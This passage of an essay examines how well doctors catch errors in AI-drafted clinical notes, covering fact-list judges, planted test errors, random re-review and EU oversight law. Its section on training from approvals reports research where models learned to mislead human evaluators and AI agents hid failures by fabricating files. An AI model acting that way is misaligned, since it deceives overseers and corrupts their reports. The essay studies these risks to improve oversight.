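The fact list gives the judge specific facts to look for. The other version puts the whole procedure into one prompt, gives the model more room to reason, and costs about a tenth as much per note.

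The next table shows how many flags each method would produce for 1,000 notes if 154 had an omission, the rate that *One note in three* found in clinical use.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge without a fact list | 13 of 154 | 55 of 846 |
| Fact list in separate steps | 38 of 154 | 23 of 846 |
| Fact list in one prompt | 57 of 154 | 52 of 846 |

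The rates behind the table give a d′ of about 0.1 for the first method and 1.2 for the other two, so the fact list improved sensitivity. But even the one-prompt version misses nearly two thirds of the notes with an omission. Of the 891 notes it doesn't flag, 97 (about 11%) have an omission. This is not much lower than the 15% for all notes, so the absence of a flag should hardly reassure a doctor.

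These figures may also change in practice. Fox and colleagues found that flagging thresholds chosen on their test notes did not carry over to notes from commercial AI scribes. Both methods also failed when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. A longer list of facts can also cause more false alarms. A simple version with about 62 unchecked facts per consultation flagged 98.7% of complete notes, because doctors don't write down everything a patient says.

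A physician reviewed ten notes on which the fact-list method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which system had produced which verdict. The physician agreed with the fact-list method every time, but was also one of the study's authors.

The idea that fact lists help human reviewers is still an inference. The physicians who checked AI replies to patients seemed to catch omissions about as often as other errors, so people may gain less from the lists than AI judges do. But the three clinicians in the study by Bedi, Lin and colleagues disagreed widely about which missing facts mattered, and a short list agreed in advance would at least settle which facts to check for. A hospital could measure the benefit by planting omissions in live drafts and giving the list to only some of its doctors.

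### The note about Maria Keller

Here is how the remedies could work on the draft note, with its wrong dose, invented advice and missing allergy.

Before opening the draft, the doctor writes down the new medicine and dose, the date of the next visit and any allergies. If the doctor remembers these correctly, the notes may expose the draft's wrong dose and missing allergy. Otherwise, those errors have to be caught in the next steps.

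The doctor then checks only the figures against the record. The draft gives her age, three weeks of cough, lisinopril 10 mg, losartan 50 mg and a return visit in four weeks. Of these five figures, only the losartan dose is wrong.

The other claims in the draft come next. Nothing in the record supports the advice that Keller return sooner if she becomes short of breath. The doctor may decide the advice is good and call her to give it, but the note should not suggest that she has already heard it.

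Finally, the doctor works in the other direction, checking the draft against a list of facts that every note about a change of medicine needs: current medicines, allergies, the new dose, the reason for the change and the follow-up. The doctor looks for the patient's allergies in the draft, doesn't find them, and so checks the record and finds the penicillin allergy.

Highlights based on the model's uncertainty might help with the first two errors, if the model was uncertain about those words. They can't mark the missing allergy, because the draft has no words about it to highlight. A panel that counted supported claims would have the same limitation. It might show that eight of the draft's ten claims had support. After the doctor corrected the dose and deleted the advice, it would show nine out of nine, with the allergy still missing.

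All this might take two or three minutes for a six-sentence note. If the doctor then asks the AI to shorten the corrected note, software should mark the differences so the doctor can see at once whether the dose or the allergy has changed again.

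## Measuring misses, and what happens to the errors that remain

Suppose Maria Keller's hospital asks its doctors to record every error they correct in AI drafts, and in one month they record 30. That could be 75% of 40 errors or 10% of 300, and the record would look the same. If there are V drafts, p is the probability that a draft contains an error, and d is the probability that the reviewer detects it, then:

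errors recorded = V × p × d

errors missed = V × p × (1 − d)

As Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow*, institutions respond only to the errors they detect. The number they record can stay the same while the number they miss grows. Suppose doctors check 1,000 drafts, 5% of which contain an error, and catch 60% of the errors. They record 30 and miss 20. The hospital then doubles the number of drafts without hiring anyone, and the doctors, with half as much time for each, catch only 30%. They still record 30 errors, but they now miss 70.

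Naito's model is theoretical, and detection is unlikely to halve exactly when time does. But research Naito cites on patent examiners gives the model some support. Examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

### Which errors are left

Review also changes the mix of errors. Suppose an AI system makes 50 conspicuous errors and 50 plausible ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the conspicuous errors but only 20% of the plausible ones. After review, 5 conspicuous errors and 40 plausible ones remain.

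| | Made | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Plausible | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 45 |

Plausible errors make up half of the errors before review, but 40 of the 45 that get through. A nurse or pharmacist who reads the approved notes will rarely see a conspicuous error and may conclude that the notes are reliable. In the record of corrections, however, 45 of the 55 entries are conspicuous errors. A hospital that uses this record to learn what its AI gets wrong will mostly find the kind of error its doctors already catch.

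Suppose the vendor uses the record to improve the system, which then makes only 10 conspicuous errors but as many plausible ones as before. Reviewers would record 9 + 10 = 19 errors instead of 55, a fall of 65%, but the number they miss would fall only from 45 to 41. If the cleaner drafts also made reviewers less careful, so that they caught only 10% of the plausible errors, they would record 14 errors and miss 46. Recorded errors would then be at their lowest, although more errors would reach patients than at the start.

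### Planting errors in live work

An organisation can measure its catch rate by planting errors in ordinary work, as researchers do in experiments. Airports have done this for more than twenty years. In June 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* described a new US system that showed baggage screeners fictional images of guns and other weapons and recorded their responses. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to a 1964 remark by Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

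*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) explains how the method works. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the X-ray again without the inserted item; otherwise, staff search the bag. In the European Union, screeners who catch too few of the fictional items must have extra training.

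Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured this as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has a reliability of:

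k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

In the first half-year, 93 planted items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. By the formula, reaching 0.9 would take nearly four times as many items. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. Reaching that level took 159 items per screener in the first half-year and 324 in the last.

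Reviewers of AI drafts would need a long time to reach such numbers. If errors were planted in 3% of notes, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day would meet 100 of them in about 167 working days, and a group of twenty such doctors would do so in less than two weeks. A hospital could therefore measure a department's catch rate fairly quickly, but it should be slow to judge individuals. A doctor who catches 80% of errors in the long run still has about a 9% chance of catching 13 or fewer of 20. In a department of 50 equally good doctors, four or five would be expected to score that low by chance.

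The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of these on average, and those who did better on the fictional items also did better on the real ones. From that average, a score one standard deviation higher on the fictional items would correspond to catching about 85% of the real ones. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

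Planted items can also show when people are getting tired. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study where screeners with a heavy workload began to miss more planted items after ten minutes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors in AI output and treating misses as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training.

### What can go wrong with planted errors

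Planted threats can be too easy to find. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search 600 planted images from a real airport, along with harmless ones. In about one in six planted images, the threat lay at an odd angle to everything around it, and screeners found these threats more easily. The researchers estimated that this made little difference overall, since the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7% without those images.

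The choice of bags mattered much more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simplest bags, the detection rate dropped about ten percentage points. A smuggler would probably choose a cluttered bag, but the software often picks a nearly empty one. The equivalent mistake with AI drafts would be to plant a wrong dose in a three-line note and assume that doctors would also catch it in a three-page one.

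Reviewers can also learn to recognise planted errors. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners caught a growing share of the fictional items over the four years, either because they got better at the job or because they recognised the images. The software's two libraries held about 500 items in total, each shown from four angles. If the airport had replaced none of them, a screener with the average number of tests would have seen each item five or six times over the four years. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year, which may not have been enough. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend a large library that represents the real threats well. Text is easier to vary than X-ray images, but doctors would soon notice if every planted error was a doubled dose.

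Buser and colleagues warn that this feedback carries a risk. A screener who reports something suspicious and learns that it was not a planted item may assume the bag is safe. A doctor could make the same mistake with the losartan dose, because the software's answer "not a planted error" means only that nobody put the error there on purpose. Covert tests reduce this risk at airports because they keep screeners expecting real threats.

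The most serious danger is that a planted error could harm someone. In an airport, the fictional gun exists only on the screen, so a screener who misses it lets an ordinary bag through. But a wrong dose planted in Keller's note would be in the text her doctor signs. The software would have to restore the correct dose before the note reached her file, and tell the doctor at once, in case the doctor had already repeated the wrong dose to Keller or a pharmacist. It would also have to work if the doctor had rewritten the sentence.

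Spain's AI regulator considers this too risky. Its guide to human oversight, AESIA (2025), recommends a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs to test the people who will oversee a system. But it restricts the mode to test environments, because using it in production could lead to real errors. That is safer, but people may check more carefully in a test than in their everyday work. A compromise would be to plant errors only in documents that can wait, such as a letter that goes out the next day, and to block their release until the software has removed the errors.

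Airports usually record only hits. The system that Buser and colleagues studied gave no usable false-alarm rate, so a screener could score well just by pressing the button often. This matters most at airports that reward or penalise screeners for their scores. A hospital could avoid the problem by also counting how often doctors "correct" statements that were right.

### Checking a random sample again

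Planted errors show how well reviewers catch the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. To find out which real errors remain, an organisation can take a random sample of approved drafts and have someone else check each one thoroughly against its source, looking both for claims the source doesn't support and for material the draft wrongly leaves out. The sample has to be random because checking only the drafts that drew complaints would leave out the errors nobody has noticed.

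Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for the share of all approved drafts that contain a serious error, calculated with Wilson's method, which suits small counts.

| Drafts checked again | Drafts with a serious error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0–7.1% |
| 200 | 6 | 1.4–6.4% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 2.1–4.3% |

Finding no serious errors in a sample of 50 drafts is weak evidence that the rest are sound, since as many as one draft in 14 could still contain one. At ten minutes per draft, checking 200 would take about 33 hours and checking 1,000 about 167 hours.

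The result also gives an estimate of the catch rate. Suppose doctors approved 10,000 drafts and corrected a serious error in 200 of them. If 6 of 200 sampled approved drafts still contain a serious error, about 300 of the 10,000 do. The doctors would have caught about 200 of 500 errors, or 40%. Given the confidence interval, between 140 and 640 errors could remain, so the true catch rate could be from 24% to 59%. This range is wide, but it rules out the 90% that a manager might have assumed.

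The second reviewer will miss errors too. If this person finds only 60% of those that remain, the real number is about 500, and the doctors' catch rate is 29%.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count animals, and their solution can help here. Two people check the same unreviewed drafts independently, and the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of the total:

total errors ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both

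The method assumes that B is as likely to find an error that A missed as any other error. This isn't true of plausible errors, which both reviewers tend to miss. If each reviewer catches 90% of the conspicuous errors and 20% of the plausible ones in the earlier example, each finds 55 of the 100. On average, 42.5 of those are errors that both found (50 × 0.9² + 50 × 0.2²). The estimated total is therefore 55 × 55 / 42.5, or about 71, so each reviewer seems to have caught 77% of the errors instead of 55%. The estimate improves if the two work differently, for example if one starts with the draft and the other with the doctor's record.

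### When approval becomes the training signal

Missed errors can also affect what an AI system produces later. Companies commonly train language models with human feedback. People rate or approve outputs, and training makes the kinds of output they approve more likely. If Keller's doctor signs the draft that contains the wrong dose, and the company counts the signature as approval, training rewards the whole draft, including the dose.

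Suppose a model loses one point for every error that a rater notices. At the catch rates in the example, it loses an average of 0.9 points for a conspicuous error and 0.2 for a plausible one. Training then discourages conspicuous errors 4.5 times as strongly as plausible ones, and the model loses no points for errors that nobody notices.

Some errors could even pay. An invented statistic can make an answer look better researched, and so earn a higher rating if the rater doesn't check it. Suppose it gains g points when the rater misses it and costs c points when the rater catches it. It raises the average reward whenever:

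d < g / (g + c)

With g = 0.3 and c = 1, the limit is about 23%. At a catch rate of 20%, the invented statistic gains 0.04 points on average, so training would slightly encourage it even if the model has no intention to deceive.

In 2024, Wen and colleagues showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training models with reinforcement learning from human feedback made human evaluators more likely to accept their wrong answers, without making the models better at the tasks. The same year, OpenAI trained AI critics that caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, though the critics also reported problems that did not exist.

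More recent research supports parts of this argument. Mitchell and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them, and another in which people gave good ratings to conversations that left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. They also describe experiments in which AI agents hid their failures by fabricating files or substituting other sources. From these findings they infer a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, and training then produces more text that is easy to approve. They did not test the loop as a whole.

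They suggest comparing approvals with an independent measure of review quality. Random re-review could provide one. Suppose a hospital rechecks 2% of approved drafts, and the company deducts 50 points for every error found this way, to make up for the 98% that nobody rechecks. If the second reviewer finds 60% of the remaining errors, the model would lose an average of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 points for a plausible error, instead of 0.2. The signal would be noisy because it would depend mostly on a few heavily weighted drafts, and the model would still lose no points for errors that both reviewers miss.

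### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of July 2026, the people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of the risk of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

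Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors human overseers catch. People who know about automation bias can still succumb to it, and the warnings that Nahar, Seo and colleagues tested in 2024 helped only a little.

These rules do not apply yet. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, they start in December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. Companies that follow an officially published standard can presume that they comply with the matching part of the law, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

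Guidance on oversight is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) say that separate guidelines on meeting the high-risk requirements will follow. The EU data protection supervisor's checklist (EDPS, 2026) calls for training on automation bias, keeping records of decisions, and looking for the underlying causes of a failure instead of a scapegoat. The Spanish guide comes closest to asking for a catch rate, since its forced-error mode would produce one, but the guide is not binding and sets no pass mark.

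That may change. In August 2026 the German standards institute, DIN, published a draft European standard on human oversight as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework*. The draft has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias". The public could comment on the draft until October.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing does not easily fit a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but whether a doctor would notice a wrong dose depends on the doctor, the workload and the error, as well as the software. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the duty to make people aware of the bias is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects causes such as the work setting. For example, a vendor can put a warning in the manual, but the hospital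 decides how many notes a doctor has to sign in an hour.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a faulty system and shifts the blame for its mistakes onto the person checking. He proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and then to submit the plan to democratic review.

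Review that catches a share d of errors leaves 1 − d of them, so it justifies accepting a system with at most 1 / (1 − d) times as many errors as would be acceptable without review. At the 55% catch rate in the earlier example, that is about 2.2 times. A hospital that would tolerate errors in 2% of unreviewed notes could therefore accept a system that gets 4.4% wrong before review. If it instead adopts one that gets 10% wrong because "a doctor checks everything", 4.5% of the notes will still be wrong after review, and patients will be worse off than with the 4.4% system and no review.

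Defenders of oversight can reply that Green's evidence counts only against careless oversight. Article 14 partly reflects his criticism, since it calls for effective oversight and names the bias that undermines it. Mitchell and colleagues accept much of his analysis but want to support reviewers with breaks, rotation, and a rule against reviewing work they would benefit from approving. Airport screeners can catch most rare threats when they have training, frequent tests and feedback. However, they look for a limited set of objects, while reviewers of AI text must watch for almost any kind of error.

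Naito instead proposes limiting how much material reaches reviewers. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers lets them keep up for only 2.6 more years. This argument concerns places where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. A hospital has more control over its workload.

Green's demand for evidence is compatible with all of these replies, and planted errors and random re-review can provide that evidence. But a law that only set a minimum catch rate would be easy to satisfy without protecting anyone. The reviewers in the example would score 90% if the planted errors were all conspicuous, 55% if half were plausible, and 20% if all were plausible. The minimum would mean little unless the law also specified which errors to plant or required an estimate of the real errors that remain.
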